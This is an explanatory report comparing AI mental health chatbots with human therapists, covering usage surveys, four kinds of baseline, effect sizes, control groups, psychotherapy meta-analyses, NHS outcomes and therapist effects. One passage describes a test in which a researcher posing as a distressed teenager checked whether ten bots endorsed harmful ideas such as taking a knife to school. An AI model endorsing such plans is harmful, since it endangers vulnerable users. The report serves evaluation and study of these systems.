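# Human Baselines for Judging AI Mental Health Support

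## What can an AI helper be compared with?

Many people now talk to AI systems about low mood, anxiety, loneliness or trouble at home, and some of these conversations closely resemble therapy. The term *AI helper* covers any conversational AI system used this way, whether or not its makers built it for that purpose. Researchers mostly judge AI helpers by comparing them with human helpers, and the result depends on which humans they choose.

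Suppose 100 people with depression use a chatbot for eight weeks, and 30 of them see their symptoms fall by at least half. If 16 would have improved that much with no help, the chatbot made the difference for about 14. If 40 would have improved that much with an ordinary therapist, someone who chose the chatbot over the therapist probably chose badly, but someone who could never have afforded the therapist did not. If two of the 100 came to serious harm during those weeks, a regulator might reasonably decide that none of these comparisons matters much.

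Many people already use AI helpers. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Advice covers more than mental health, though, and surveys specifically about mental health find lower figures. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the American health policy organisation KFF, found that 16% of US adults, and 28% of those under 30, had asked a chatbot about their mental health in the past year. *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (Gotkine, 2026) gives a figure of 19.2% for American adolescents and young adults.

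### Therapy and its ingredients

By one estimate there are more than 500 kinds of psychotherapy, so any definition has to be loose. *Waiting for a digital therapist* (2023), a theoretical paper on whether AI could ever deliver therapy, starts from the American Psychological Association's definition of it as communication between patients and therapists that aims to relieve distress, find solutions to problems in the patient's life, and change ways of thinking and acting that interfere with work and relationships. A good friend can do some of this, but a therapist has professional training, the attention goes only to the client, and the two meet at agreed times for an agreed length. A chatbot's attention, if it can be called that, also goes entirely to the user, but there is no appointment and no professional.

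Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is the type of therapy that matters most here, because many chatbots borrow from it. It is a structured treatment for unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. A client who thinks "Nobody loves me" learns to notice that they are generalising from one bad event to their whole life, and then to replace the thought with a fairer one. To change behaviour, a client with a phobia practises facing what they fear, which therapists call exposure.

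Exposure is an example of a *specific factor*, a technique particular to one therapy. *Common factors* are ingredients that most therapies share, such as a trusting relationship, empathy and the expectation of getting better. The *therapeutic alliance* is the bond between client and helper and their agreement on goals and the tasks for reaching them. Psychologists have argued for about a century over which of these factors make therapy effective.

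### Kinds of AI helper

Older mental health chatbots follow a script. *Waiting for a digital therapist* reproduces a sample conversation with Woebot, for years one of the best-known of these bots. The user types a line about feeling bad and then mostly taps ready-made replies, sometimes with only one available. The program explains that thoughts affect feelings and asks whether "Nobody loves me" assumes that things will stay bad. If the user answers "yes", it labels the error overgeneralization. Because the developers control the lines, such a bot is unlikely to say anything shocking, but it also cannot follow a user onto a topic the script does not cover.

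General language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write a new reply to each message and can discuss almost any topic. Their makers did not design them as therapists, but people use them for comfort. One 15-year-old interviewed for NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) had been so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. Purpose-built therapy models use the same technology, with training and safeguards for mental health work. The most discussed trial of such a model tested Therabot, which comes from a laboratory at Dartmouth College.

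Real products don't fit neatly into these categories. For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, a researcher posing as a troubled teenager tested ten bots that a teenager looking for help could end up using. Four were purpose-built, two were general assistants told to act as therapists, two were companion bots (which normally play a friend or partner), and two were "therapist" characters on a role-playing platform.

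Campbell, in *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?*, noted in 2025 that most of the chatbots researchers had studied were scripted and built on CBT. Results for those chatbots, good or bad, are weak evidence of how a general model would handle a late-night conversation.

### Four baselines

The *typical human baseline* is the performance of an average practitioner under ordinary working conditions. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) comes close to this baseline by comparing language models' replies to real mental health questions with replies written by therapists. The models' replies were comparable in perceived quality. But writing a single reply to a stranger is a small and rather unusual part of a therapist's job, and the study does not establish whether its ratings predict clinical benefit.

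A more demanding comparison is the *best-practice baseline*, the performance of well-trained, supervised practitioners, as in a good clinical trial. Kabrel (2025) in effect uses this baseline in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* Before anyone calls AI therapy comparable, Kabrel wants evidence that its benefits last, ideally from at least 6 to 12 months of follow-up, that it can handle severe and high-risk cases, and that it can bring about changes deeper than symptom relief, such as the ability to form close and lasting friendships. Kabrel concedes that human therapy does not always achieve such deep changes, but argues that it has shown it can. The standard is therefore what therapy can do when it goes well, and many working therapists might fall short of it too.

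Companies sometimes treat evidence for the best-practice baseline as evidence for their chatbots. *Waiting for a digital therapist* calls this the "efficacy overflow argument": the chatbot uses the principles of CBT, and CBT has good evidence behind it, so the chatbot does too. The conclusion does not follow, because the evidence comes from trained therapists seeing people one to one over many sessions. A chatbot that applies the same principles is a different treatment and has to be tested separately.

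The *available-alternative baseline* is whatever would happen to this particular user without the AI. That might be a therapist, a waiting list, a friend, a self-help book or nothing. In a trial that *Artificial intelligence as a predictive tool for mental health status* describes, researchers randomly assigned 83 university students to four weeks with a chatbot or four weeks of self-help reading, and the chatbot group improved more. For a student who would otherwise have bought a book, that is the right comparison. For others the alternative is a friend: in a British poll from October 2026, covered in Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*, more than half of the adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than friends or family. (That is a verdict from people who had already chosen to ask a machine.)

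Nobody directly observes this baseline, which is what people would have done without AI. In the KFF poll, 58% of those who asked AI about their mental health did not follow up with a professional. This could mean that AI is reaching people who would otherwise have had no help, but it could equally mean that some of them would have seen a professional if they had not talked to a chatbot. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured ones to use AI for mental health information (30% against 14%). Among everyone who used AI for any kind of health question, 19% gave the cost of seeing a professional as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular doctor or could not get an appointment. For a sizeable minority, then, the realistic alternative may well be no help at all. Far more of them, 65%, wanted something quick, and we don't know what they would have done otherwise.

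The last option is an *absolute standard*, a level of benefit or safety fixed in advance without reference to human performance. *MindEval* (2025), a benchmark for AI therapy conversations, has a language model score each conversation from 1 to 6 against written criteria, where 1 means major failures that undermine safety or therapeutic value and 3 is an acceptable baseline with notable limitations. But the model is also told that most AI conversations should score between 2 and 4 and almost none should score 6, so the scores partly grade AI systems relative to one another. The test with the ten bots has a clearer pass mark. The researcher proposed six bad ideas, including bringing a knife to school and staying in one's bedroom for a month, and recorded whether the bot endorsed them. This standard is still indirectly a human one, because the researcher picked ideas that any competent licensed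 clinician would be likely to oppose.

The field has not settled on any of the four. *A Paradigm Shift in Progress*, a review of generative AI in mental health care, describes the lack of a clear standard as an obstacle for clinicians and regulators, and notes that AI companies have begun to propose their own benchmarks. Companies had already made comparisons in their marketing. Woebot's website called the product an "ally" and avoided the word therapist, but it also promised that "There's no such thing as appointments or waiting rooms here", which invites comparison with a visit to a therapist rather than a book. The makers of Tess, another chatbot, advertised it as 98% cheaper than face-to-face therapy.

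### Putting a number on the benefit

Trials report benefit in a few standard ways, which can be illustrated with invented figures. This example compares the same 100 chatbot users with 100 similar people who get no treatment for the eight weeks. Everyone fills in a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, and both groups start at an average of 16. At the end, the chatbot group averages 11 and the untreated group 14. The standard deviation within each group is 6 points.

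The *effect size* is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation: (14 − 11) / 6 = 0.5. Researchers write it as *d*, or as *g* when they apply a small correction for sample size. Dividing by the standard deviation lets them compare trials that used different questionnaires. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as large.

The *response rate* is the share of patients whose symptoms fall by at least half. In the example, it is 30% with the chatbot and 16% without. The measure is crude. Someone whose score drops from 24 to 12 counts as a success but may still be quite unwell, while someone who drops from 16 to 9 counts as a failure. The rate also depends on whether people who quit are counted. If 25 of the 100 chatbot users quit and the researchers leave them out, the response rate becomes 30 out of 75, or 40%. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024)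 avoid this in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* by counting patients with missing results as non-responders.

The *number needed to treat* is how many people must use the chatbot for one more of them to respond than would have done so anyway. It is 1 divided by the difference between the two response rates, here 1 / (0.30 − 0.16), or about 7. The other six either would have responded anyway or did not improve enough to count as responding.

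### Who is in the other group

All three measures need a control group because depression often lifts by itself. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* cites an analysis of trials with an untreated group, in which spontaneous change accounted for about 35% of the treatment effect in depression. If a chatbot company reports only how much its users improved, its figure includes improvement that would have happened without the chatbot.

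Control groups get different things in different trials. With a *waiting-list control*, people are promised the treatment after the trial. *Usual care* means whatever their doctor or local service would normally provide, which can be a lot or next to nothing. A *placebo* is easy to make for a drug but very hard to make for a conversation, because a sham therapy still offers attention and some hope of feeling better, which may be part of what works. Kabrel sensibly suggests a control chatbot that chats pleasantly without therapeutic content, but if pleasant chat itself helps, the placebo is also a treatment. In an *active comparison*, the control group gets another real intervention. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* reports a small trial of a structured therapy chatbot against ChatGPT, in which neither did significantly better. Such a comparison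 can help people choose between the two products, but it can't show how much either helps compared with doing nothing.

Now suppose the second group in the invented trial had received usual care and improved a little more than people on a waiting list do. The chatbot group's results are the same as before, with an average final score of 11 and 30 responders.

| Control group | Average final score | Responders out of 100 | Chatbot's effect size | Number needed to treat |
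|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 14 | 16 | 0.50 | 7 |
| Usual care | 12.5 | 23 | 0.25 | 14 |

The benefit has halved, and nothing about the chatbot or its users has changed.

Real trials show the same pattern. Cuijpers and colleagues pooled 333 trials of therapy for adult depression, with 41,480 participants, and found an average effect size of 0.95 against waiting lists and 0.63 against usual care. The gap remained after they adjusted for other differences between the two sets of trials. It seems to come from the control groups. People on waiting lists improved by 0.37 standard deviations during a trial and people in usual care by 0.64, while treated patients did about equally well in both kinds of trial. An earlier analysis by the same group estimated the disadvantage of being on a waiting list, compared with usual care, at 0.29, which is about the size of an antidepressant's advantage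 over a placebo pill.

The reason waiting lists do this is less clear. Part of it must be that usual care often includes some treatment. People who expect to be treated soon may also put off changing anything until treatment starts. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* summarises an older review that fits this idea. In that review, therapies looked better when compared with waiting lists than with no treatment, which could mean that being promised help is slightly worse than not being promised any. Disappointment at not being treated should have the opposite effect, since people on a waiting list know they will eventually be treated.

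Effect sizes from different trials are hard to compare when the control groups differ. In Therabot's trial, effects on depression were about 0.85 to 0.90, and Campbell observes that these exceed the figures usually reported for common antidepressants, around 0.31. But the antidepressant figure comes from trials against placebo pills, while Therabot was compared with a waiting list. If chatbots follow the pattern that Cuijpers and colleagues found, Therabot's effect would have been about a third smaller against usual care. That estimate is a guess, because their analysis excluded treatments without human support.

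## How well does therapy given by people work?

In 1952 the psychologist Hans Eysenck argued that psychotherapy didn't work. He compared reported recovery among neurotic patients who had received it with the best estimates he could find of recovery without it. Most patients got better either way, and he saw no sign that therapy helped. His evidence was weak because most of the patients hadn't been randomly assigned to therapy or no therapy, but nobody answered him convincingly for 25 years.

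In 1977, Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass pooled about 400 controlled trials with some 50,000 patients and found an average effect size of 0.68, which means that the typical treated patient was better off than 75% of the untreated ones. Eysenck called the exercise "meta-silliness". But as Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues (2018) recount in *Was Eysenck right after all?*, the rest of health care adopted meta-analysis, and most researchers considered the question settled. Cuijpers (2026), in *Efficacy of psychotherapies for mental disorders*, draws on meta-analyses of more than 1,000 randomised trials, which leave little doubt that therapy works, although researchers still dispute how well.

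### What happens to patients in trials

Much of the modern evidence comes from Metapsy, a large collection of therapy trials whose scientific director is the psychologist Pim Cuijpers. The Mental Elf's *Just how good are different psychotherapies for common mental health problems?* summarises the group's 2024 meta-analysis of eight disorders, which is probably the best single overview of how well therapy works in trials. The meta-analysis covers 441 randomised trials and 33,881 patients, 19,769 in therapy and 14,112 in control groups. All the patients had a diagnosis from a clinical interview. The control groups received usual care, a placebo pill or a place on a waiting list. Treatment averaged about 12 sessions, ranging from about three for specific phobias to more than 50 for borderline personality disorder.

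| Disorder | Response rate with therapy | 95% confidence interval | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 42% | 39–45% | 4.8 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 38% | 33–43% | 4.8 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 38% | 30–47% | 2.4 |
| Panic disorder | 38% | 33–43% | 5.0 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 36% | 30–42% | 5.2 |
| Social anxiety disorder | 32% | 29–37% | 4.8 |
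| Specific phobia | 32% | 23–42% | 4.6 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 24% | 15–36% | not given |

In each of the eight disorders, fewer than half of the treated patients responded, meaning their symptoms fell by at least half. For borderline personality disorder, the researchers could not show that therapy raised the response rate.

These percentages are estimates, because many trials don't report how many patients responded. The researchers calculated them from average scores and their spread. In the invented chatbot trial, users started at an average of 16 and ended at 11, with a standard deviation of 6. The threshold for response is half the starting average, which is 8. That is half a standard deviation below 11, so if the scores follow a bell curve, about 31% of people fall below it. The method is rough because it treats everyone as if they had started at the average, but it allows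 comparisons between trials that used different questionnaires. The researchers again counted drop-outs as non-responders.

For depression, the closest matching control-group rate comes from the 333 trials that Cuijpers and colleagues pooled, in which 39% of treated patients responded, against 17% of controls. The number needed to treat is therefore 1 / (0.39 − 0.17), or about 4.5, close to the 4.8 in the table. At these rates, out of 100 people with depression who have therapy, about 17 would have responded without it, 22 respond because of it, and 61 don't respond.

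The same arithmetic is a reason to distrust the most impressive number in the table, the number needed to treat of 2.4 for obsessive-compulsive disorder. With a response rate of 38%, the number needed to treat can't be lower than 2.6, even if no control patients responded. The published figure, which has a confidence interval of 1.6 to 3.7, must come from some other calculation.

### Why published effects are too large

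Whether the difference can be credited to therapy depends on how fair the trials were, and many were not very fair. The 2018 reassessment covered 369 comparisons of therapy with a control group in adults with depression. Before any corrections, the average effect was 0.70, almost exactly what Smith and Glass had found.

Waiting lists account for part of that figure. Poor trial methods account for more. The researchers checked whether the allocation to groups was properly random, whether staff could see in advance which group the next patient would join, whether the people rating symptoms knew who had had therapy, and whether the analysis kept the drop-outs in. It's easy to see how a lapse could flatter the therapy. A recruiter who knows that the next place is on the waiting list might save it for someone who looks less promising, and a rater who knows that a patient has just finished therapy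 might see improvement that isn't there. Trials with the highest risk of such biases found an average effect of 1.11. Those with the lowest risk found 0.46, and fewer than a quarter of the studies were in that group. (Some of the others may have been perfectly sound. Older papers often didn't describe how the randomisation worked, and the researchers counted silence as a risk.)

Publication bias can also inflate the average effect. Small trials can miss the true effect by a wide margin in either direction, just by chance. If nearly all the published ones overestimate it, trials that found smaller effects probably went unpublished. A statistical method called trim and fill estimates how many trials are missing, adds mirror images of the overestimates, and recalculates the average. This sounds a bit like inventing data, and the method has critics, but a separate check gave a similar result.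 Researchers traced unpublished depression trials that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and adding those results lowered the average effect by about as much as trim and fill does.

With all three corrections, the effect fell from 0.63 to 0.31. The starting figure is 0.63 because the researchers also excluded trials from non-Western countries, which reported larger effects. The effect of CBT fell from 0.62 to 0.29, and the effect of psychodynamic therapy, which descends from Freud's methods, no longer differed reliably from zero. An effect of 0.31 means that the typical treated patient ends up better off than about 62% of the control group, compared with the 75% that Smith and Glass reported. It is only slightly above 0.24, which Cuijpers and colleagues use as a rough threshold for a difference that matters clinically. Because some biases can't be corrected for, they would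 not rule out that Eysenck had been right.

### The reply

Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2018), in *Is psychotherapy effective?*, thought this went much too far. They argued that testing Eysenck's claim that therapy was no better than no treatment requires comparing therapy with no treatment, and that a waiting list is the nearest thing to it that ethics allows. Usual care, in their view, was unsuitable because in some of the trials it included antidepressants or supportive therapy from experienced practitioners, so those trials compared therapy with other treatments.

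Munder and colleagues also doubted that being on a waiting list keeps people from improving. The main evidence that it does was a 2014 analysis in which patients on waiting lists seemed to do worse than people who got no treatment. But the no-treatment trials had recruited students and members of the public who hadn't asked for help, most of them with mild or moderate symptoms. Therapy does little for such people, so they do nearly as well without it. Munder and colleagues pointed out that waiting-list patients in depression trials improve by about 0.40 standard deviations, perhaps partly because they look forward to a treatment they couldn't get elsewhere. If so, comparing therapy with a waiting list could make it look less effective than it is.

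They also objected to what counted as therapy. At least 61 of the 369 comparisons tested something Eysenck would not have recognised as psychotherapy. In one study, researchers gave patients a self-help book and asked them to finish it within a month. In another, the helpers were nurses with no particular expertise in mental health.

Munder and colleagues then re-analysed the same data. They kept only the 71 comparisons that tested individual or group therapy in adults with a diagnosis of depression, and corrected for publication bias. Therapy beat waiting lists by 0.75, usual care by 0.31, and other controls, such as placebo pills, by 0.43.

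Both sides arrived at 0.31 by different methods once they excluded comparisons with waiting lists. They mostly disagree about which comparison matters. Eysenck asked whether patients would have got better anyway, and on that question the reply is more convincing, because usual care is still care. But 0.75 is probably too high. Munder and colleagues found discrepancies in the ratings of trial quality and decided not to use them, so the poorly run trials stayed in. A later meta-analysis of depression trials, *Does the use of pharmacotherapy interact with the effects of psychotherapy?*, found 0.71 overall but 0.45 in trials at low risk of bias. It also estimated that the result of a new trial would be likely to fall between −0.48 and 1.91, a range so wide that no single average describes therapy for depression very well.

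The gain also depends on what usual care consists of. *Toward a paradigm shift in treatment and research of mental disorders* (Leichsenring, Steinert and Ioannidis, 2019) cites a meta-analysis that separated kinds of usual care. CBT beat minimal contact by 0.71 but treatment by a general practitioner by only 0.20.

### Other disorders, and drugs

The pattern extends beyond depression, the most heavily studied disorder. The Mental Elf's *One therapy, many disorders* describes a 2025 series of meta-analyses of CBT, covering 375 trials and nearly 33,000 adults across 11 disorders. The effect size was above 0.94 for every disorder when CBT was compared with waiting lists, and ranged from 0.22 to 1.13 when it was compared with usual care. Only 10% of the trials were at low risk of bias, and 56% were at high risk. When the researchers removed the high-risk trials, some of the benefits were no longer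 statistically significant, particularly for obsessive-compulsive and bipolar disorder.

An umbrella review pools meta-analyses. *More Treatment, but Not Less Anxiety and Mood Disorders* compares two such reviews. The 2014 review found an average effect of 0.50 across therapies and drugs for mental disorders. The 2022 review included only trials that compared treatment with a placebo or usual care, and it found 0.34 for psychotherapy and 0.36 for drugs. On a 27-point depression questionnaire with a standard deviation of 6 points, an effect of 0.34 is about two points. Falk Leichsenring, who led the 2022 review, had also signed Munder's reply. The two positions are consistent because therapy can be much better than nothing and only slightly better than the usual alternatives.

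The 2022 review also looked at trials that compared therapy directly with drugs, and found no reliable difference. Patients who got both did better, by 0.31, than those who got only one. The reviewers suspected that treatment research, as currently conducted, had reached a ceiling.

### Ordinary care

Clinical trials come closest to the best-practice baseline. The most detailed figures for the typical human baseline come from NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression, which relies heavily on CBT. According to NHS England (2026), 58,029 referrals finished a course of treatment in June 2026, and 68.5% of them showed *reliable improvement*, meaning a change too large to attribute to noise in the questionnaires. Of the 55,518 that had started above the clinical threshold, 48.1% *reliably recovered*, meaning they improved reliably and ended below the threshold.

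These numbers have been stable for a long time. NHS England put the simple recovery rate, which is based only on whether patients end below the threshold, at 50.7% in May 2026. Pulse's *NHS claims IAPT programme had over 50% ‘recovery’ rate last year*, which uses the service's old name, gave 51% for 2017/18.

The NHS's 48% recovery rate cannot be compared directly with the 42% response rate in trials for depression, because recovery and response are different measures. On a questionnaire with a threshold of 10, a patient whose score falls from 22 to 11 has responded, because the score has halved, but has not recovered, because it is still above the threshold. A patient who goes from 14 to 8 has recovered without responding. A service that sees many people just above the threshold will report more recoveries than one that sees mostly severe cases, even if its therapists are no better.

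The NHS figure also leaves out most of the people who quit. A completed course can be as short as two sessions, as Wells notes in *Exploring the relationship between psychotropic medication usage and Talking Therapies treatment outcomes*, but many people don't get that far. PoliticsHome reported that 1.24 million people entered treatment in 2021/22 and 688,000 finished a course, which is about 55%. Leichsenring and colleagues put the drop-out rate in trials at about 20%. If the 55% still holds, and if nobody who left early recovered, then only about 27% of those who enter treatment reliably recover. That estimate is too low, because some people stop coming when they feel better, but the method is closer to the one used in trials. The true figure could be anywhere between 27% and 48%.

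The bigger problem is that the NHS figures have no control group, and people tend to look for help when they feel at their worst. In the 333 depression trials, treated patients improved by 1.48 standard deviations from start to end, while control patients improved by 0.51. So about a third of the treated patients' improvement would probably have happened without the therapy.

The NHS recovery rate of 48 in 100 is compatible with either a very good service or a fairly weak one, because nobody knows how many patients would have recovered untreated. If 20 in 100 would have, therapy would account for about 28 of the 48 recoveries, and the number needed to treat would be between 3 and 4. If 35 in 100 would have, therapy would account for only 13, and the number needed to treat would be nearly 8. Both guesses are plausible. Only 17% of controls in the depression trials responded, but Leichsenring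 and colleagues report response rates of 35% to 40% among patients who took placebo pills for depression or anxiety.

### Is human therapy mediocre?

People who call therapy mediocre could mean that many patients don't respond to it, that patients improve only modestly more than they would have without it, or that ordinary therapists are much less effective than the best ones. They often conflate these claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

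Many patients don't respond to therapy. Even in trials, between 58% and 76% of patients, depending on the disorder, finish a single course of treatment without their symptoms halving. In Metapsy's *Does psychotherapy work?*, a page for patients, Cuijpers writes that most people who receive mental health treatment do get better eventually, though often not after the first treatment.

Good evidence also shows that people who receive therapy improve modestly more than control groups who receive some kind of care. Estimates of the effect size cluster around 0.3, even among researchers who disagree about many other questions. The gain is larger when the control group receives no care.

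It is much harder to show from outcome figures that ordinary practice falls short of the best. The NHS numbers can't settle this, for the reasons above. Trials often exclude patients who have several disorders at once, but ordinary therapists have to treat them, so worse results in a clinic could come from harder cases. The essay *Is more psychotherapy a dead horse?* notes that far more people get treatment than in the 1980s, yet mental disorders have not become less common. One review of the possible explanations attributed much of this to poor delivery of treatments in everyday settings, along with inflated estimates of how well they work. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the number of people who are ill also depends on how many fall ill, which therapists don't control. Differences between individual therapists are a more direct test.

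Therapy's disappointing record seems to come more from the difficulty of the problems than from poor therapists. If unskilled therapists were the main obstacle, one would expect drugs to do better than therapy, since a pill contains the same dose whoever prescribes it, but they do not. Therapists in trials usually have more training and supervision than most, yet fewer than half of their patients respond. Cuijpers estimates that even evidence-based care could remove only about 40% of the burden of mental disorders.

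The people giving therapy may still be partly responsible for its limited results. Leichsenring and colleagues cite a survey of psychotherapy studies in leading journals, which found that only 11% adequately reported whether therapists had delivered the treatment as intended. Some of the therapy described as "best practice" in trials may therefore have fallen short of it. Combining therapy with drugs also brings extra benefit, which shows that patients on a single treatment have room to improve.

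Still, therapy seems to fail mostly because the problems are hard to treat. If so, a chatbot could follow the CBT manual perfectly in every session and more than half of its depressed users would probably still not respond to treatment.

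## How much do human helpers differ, and does training matter?

Average results hide how much therapists differ from one another. Ricks (1974) reported the adult outcomes of disturbed adolescents treated by two therapists. Four of the first therapist's 15 patients had developed schizophrenia as adults, compared with 11 of the second's 13. According to *A systematic review of therapist effects* (Johns, Barkham and colleagues, 2019), the adolescents called the first therapist "supershrink". That therapist made more effort, found help outside the therapy and got on better with the parents. The second became depressed and had little energy for the most disturbed patients.

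This comparison of two therapists and 28 patients is weak evidence, since the second therapist may have had sicker patients. But if therapists differ even a fraction as much as these two seemed to, the typical human baseline is the middle of a wide range. A chatbot could then look good or bad depending on which therapists the researchers recruit.

### Measuring the difference

The *therapist effect* is the share of the variation in clients' outcomes that is due to which therapist they had. To estimate it, researchers first predict each client's outcome from their starting score and often their age and other characteristics. If one therapist's clients mostly do better than predicted and another's mostly do worse, some of the unexplained variation is between therapists. A multilevel model, which groups clients by therapist, separates that part from the variation among clients of the same therapist.

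In the British data behind *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, the variance between therapists was 2.12 and the variance among clients of the same therapist was 34.64. The therapist effect is therefore 2.12 / (2.12 + 34.64), or 5.8%.

That is a fairly ordinary result. Johns and colleagues found an average of 5% across 20 studies, with individual studies ranging from 0.2% to 29%. The handbook chapter *Integration and Conclusions* (2021) gives a range of 5% to 8%. Much of the spread between individual studies is probably noise. Methodologists recommend about 100 therapists for a reliable estimate and accept 50, but the median study in Baldwin and Imel's earlier review of 46 studies had nine.

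Baldwin and Imel found a therapist effect of about 3% in trials and 7% in routine care. One would expect this gap, because trials select similar patients, give therapists a manual and supervise them closely. Johns and colleagues found the opposite, 8.2% in trials and 5% in routine care, but their trial figure came from only three trials.

A better test compares trial and routine care inside one organisation. Barkham, Saxon and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the relation between trials methodology and practice-based evidence*, did this with an NHS service that had hosted a large depression trial. They measured change from first to last session in both settings. The therapist effect was 6.2% across everyone the service treated and 3.9% among the trial's patients, though the trial figure could not be distinguished from zero with so few people. In the trial's own assessments, the effect was 1.9%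 at six months and close to zero at twelve months, though only 267 patients remained in the twelve-month analysis.

Several other recent estimates are lower. *Heterogeneity of Treatment Outcomes Across Therapists and Sites* (Petter, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) analysed a German trial for chronic depression. *Routine Online Psychological Therapy in an Insurance-Based Care Setting* covers ordinary therapy that clients received online. Two more studies cover internet CBT, in which clients work through written lessons while a therapist sends feedback and encouragement. *Therapist effects in internet-delivered cognitive behavior therapy for anxiety and depression* (Feliciano, Staples and colleagues, 2026) examined a national clinic in Australia, and *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention* (Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues, 2026) examined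 three German trials.

| Source | Setting | Therapists | Clients | Therapist effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkham and colleagues | Face-to-face, trial patients | 49 | 363 | 3.9% |
| Barkham and colleagues | Face-to-face, whole service | 110 | 6,258 | 6.2% |
| Petter and colleagues | Face-to-face, trial | 79 | 255 | 1.1% |
| *Routine Online Psychological Therapy in an Insurance-Based Care Setting* | Online, routine care | 91 | 1,221 | 0–2.9% |
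| Feliciano and colleagues | Internet CBT, routine care | 44 | 8,145 | 1.4–1.5% |
| Heinrich and colleagues | Internet CBT, three trials | 40, 21 and 10 | 4,589 | 0.2–0.7% |

Therapists seem to differ less when the treatment leaves them less to decide. *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression* analyses a Dutch trial that compared CBT from a manual with a flexible psychodynamic therapy. Therapists accounted for 2% to 6% of the variation in outcomes in CBT and 10% to 16% in the psychodynamic therapy, but the gap was statistically significant only when clinicians rated the depression.

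*The Role of Practitioner Resilience and Mindfulness in Effective Practice* notes that some researchers think therapist effects are largely an artefact of method, because several careful studies have found almost none. Those studies tend to involve one disorder and one protocol. *Implementation of Cognitive Therapy for PTSD in routine clinical care* lists three trials for post-traumatic stress disorder that looked for differences between therapists. Two found none, and in the third, one therapist who was new to the protocol did significantly worse than the rest. So therapist effects are probably real in ordinary practice, and good protocols probably shrink them.

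### What 5% means for clients

Five per cent of the variance is a larger difference between therapists than it sounds, because variance is in squared units. If the standard deviation of client outcomes is 1, the variance is also 1, and the variance between therapists is 0.05. The standard deviation between therapists is the square root of 0.05, about 0.22.

If therapists' true effectiveness follows a bell curve, the average therapist in the top tenth is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Each of those standard deviations corresponds to 0.22 standard deviations in client outcomes, so clients of the top tenth end up 0.39 standard deviations better off than the average therapist's clients, and clients of the bottom tenth end up 0.39 worse off. The gap between the two groups is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the usual convention. On a depression questionnaire with a standard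 deviation of 6, it is nearly 5 points.

In the British data, the average therapist's clients improved by 7.8 points. The standard deviation between therapists was 1.46 points, so clients of the top tenth of therapists would improve by about 10.4 points and clients of the bottom tenth by about 5.3. This fits Baldwin and Imel's finding that the most effective therapists were about twice as effective as the least effective.

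Therapy beats usual care by an average effect size of only about 0.3, so going from an average therapist to one in the top tenth could matter as much as having therapy instead of usual care. By the same arithmetic, a therapist in the bottom tenth may do no better than usual care. Even so, a randomly chosen client of a top-tenth therapist would have a better outcome than a randomly chosen client of a bottom-tenth therapist only about 71% of the time.

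Besides a bell curve, these figures assume that therapists see comparable clients or that the statistical model has corrected for any differences. Few services assign clients at random, and the model can correct only for differences that somebody measured, so a therapist who regularly gets the most chaotic cases could look bad for that reason alone. The same differences between therapists also make up a larger share of the variance when clients are more alike.

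The "top tenth" also means the therapists who really are the best, and they are very hard to identify. When a therapist has ten clients, the median caseload in the insurance-based service, luck alone makes their average result vary by about 0.31 standard deviations, which is more than the 0.22 by which therapists truly differ. Even with four years of records, Barkham and colleagues could distinguish only 25 of the 110 therapists from the average, 10 as better and 15 as worse.

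According to *Predicting treatment success and failure* (2025), therapists in the top quarter achieve by the second session about what those in the bottom quarter achieve by the tenth. Such comparisons exaggerate the gap if researchers rank therapists by the same results that they then compare, because some of the top-ranked therapists were merely lucky.

The choice of therapists can decide the result of a comparison with AI. If the therapist effect is 5%, a chatbot that matched the average therapist would do better than about half of all therapists but worse than the top tenth by 0.39 standard deviations. It would do worse than a hand-picked panel and better than a group of weak therapists, and both results would be correct. Barkham and colleagues found little support for the common assumption that trials recruit the better therapists. The 49 therapists in the trial included 5 of the 10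 best in the service and 9 of the 15 worst.

### Credentials and experience

There is surprisingly little evidence that choosing therapists by their training and experience is a good way to find the better ones.

In the best-known experiment, from 1979, Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley had highly experienced psychotherapists treat 15 college students with depression or anxiety, while a comparable group saw college professors with no training in therapy. On average, the professors' clients improved as much as the therapists' clients, although Strupp and Hadley had expected the therapists' technical skills to give them an advantage.

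But the researchers had chosen the professors for their ability to form understanding relationships, so the experiment doesn't show that anybody could have done the same. It also had only 15 people in each group, which is enough to reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. That is larger than the whole benefit of therapy over a waiting list, so the professionals could have been considerably better without the difference showing up in the results.

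In the same year, Joseph Durlak reviewed 42 studies that compared professionals with *paraprofessionals*, helpers with little training, such as community volunteers. Durlak concluded that the paraprofessionals did as well or better. A 1984 review by Hattie, Sharpley and Rogers found that paraprofessionals' clients improved more. *Does Professional Training Make a Therapist More Effective?* (1985) rejected that conclusion because it rested on unsuitable studies and faulty statistics. Without the problematic studies, the two groups did about equally well, with perhaps a slight advantage for professionals in brief treatments and with older patients. *Who (or What) Can Do Psychotherapy* (1994) also judged the effects comparable.

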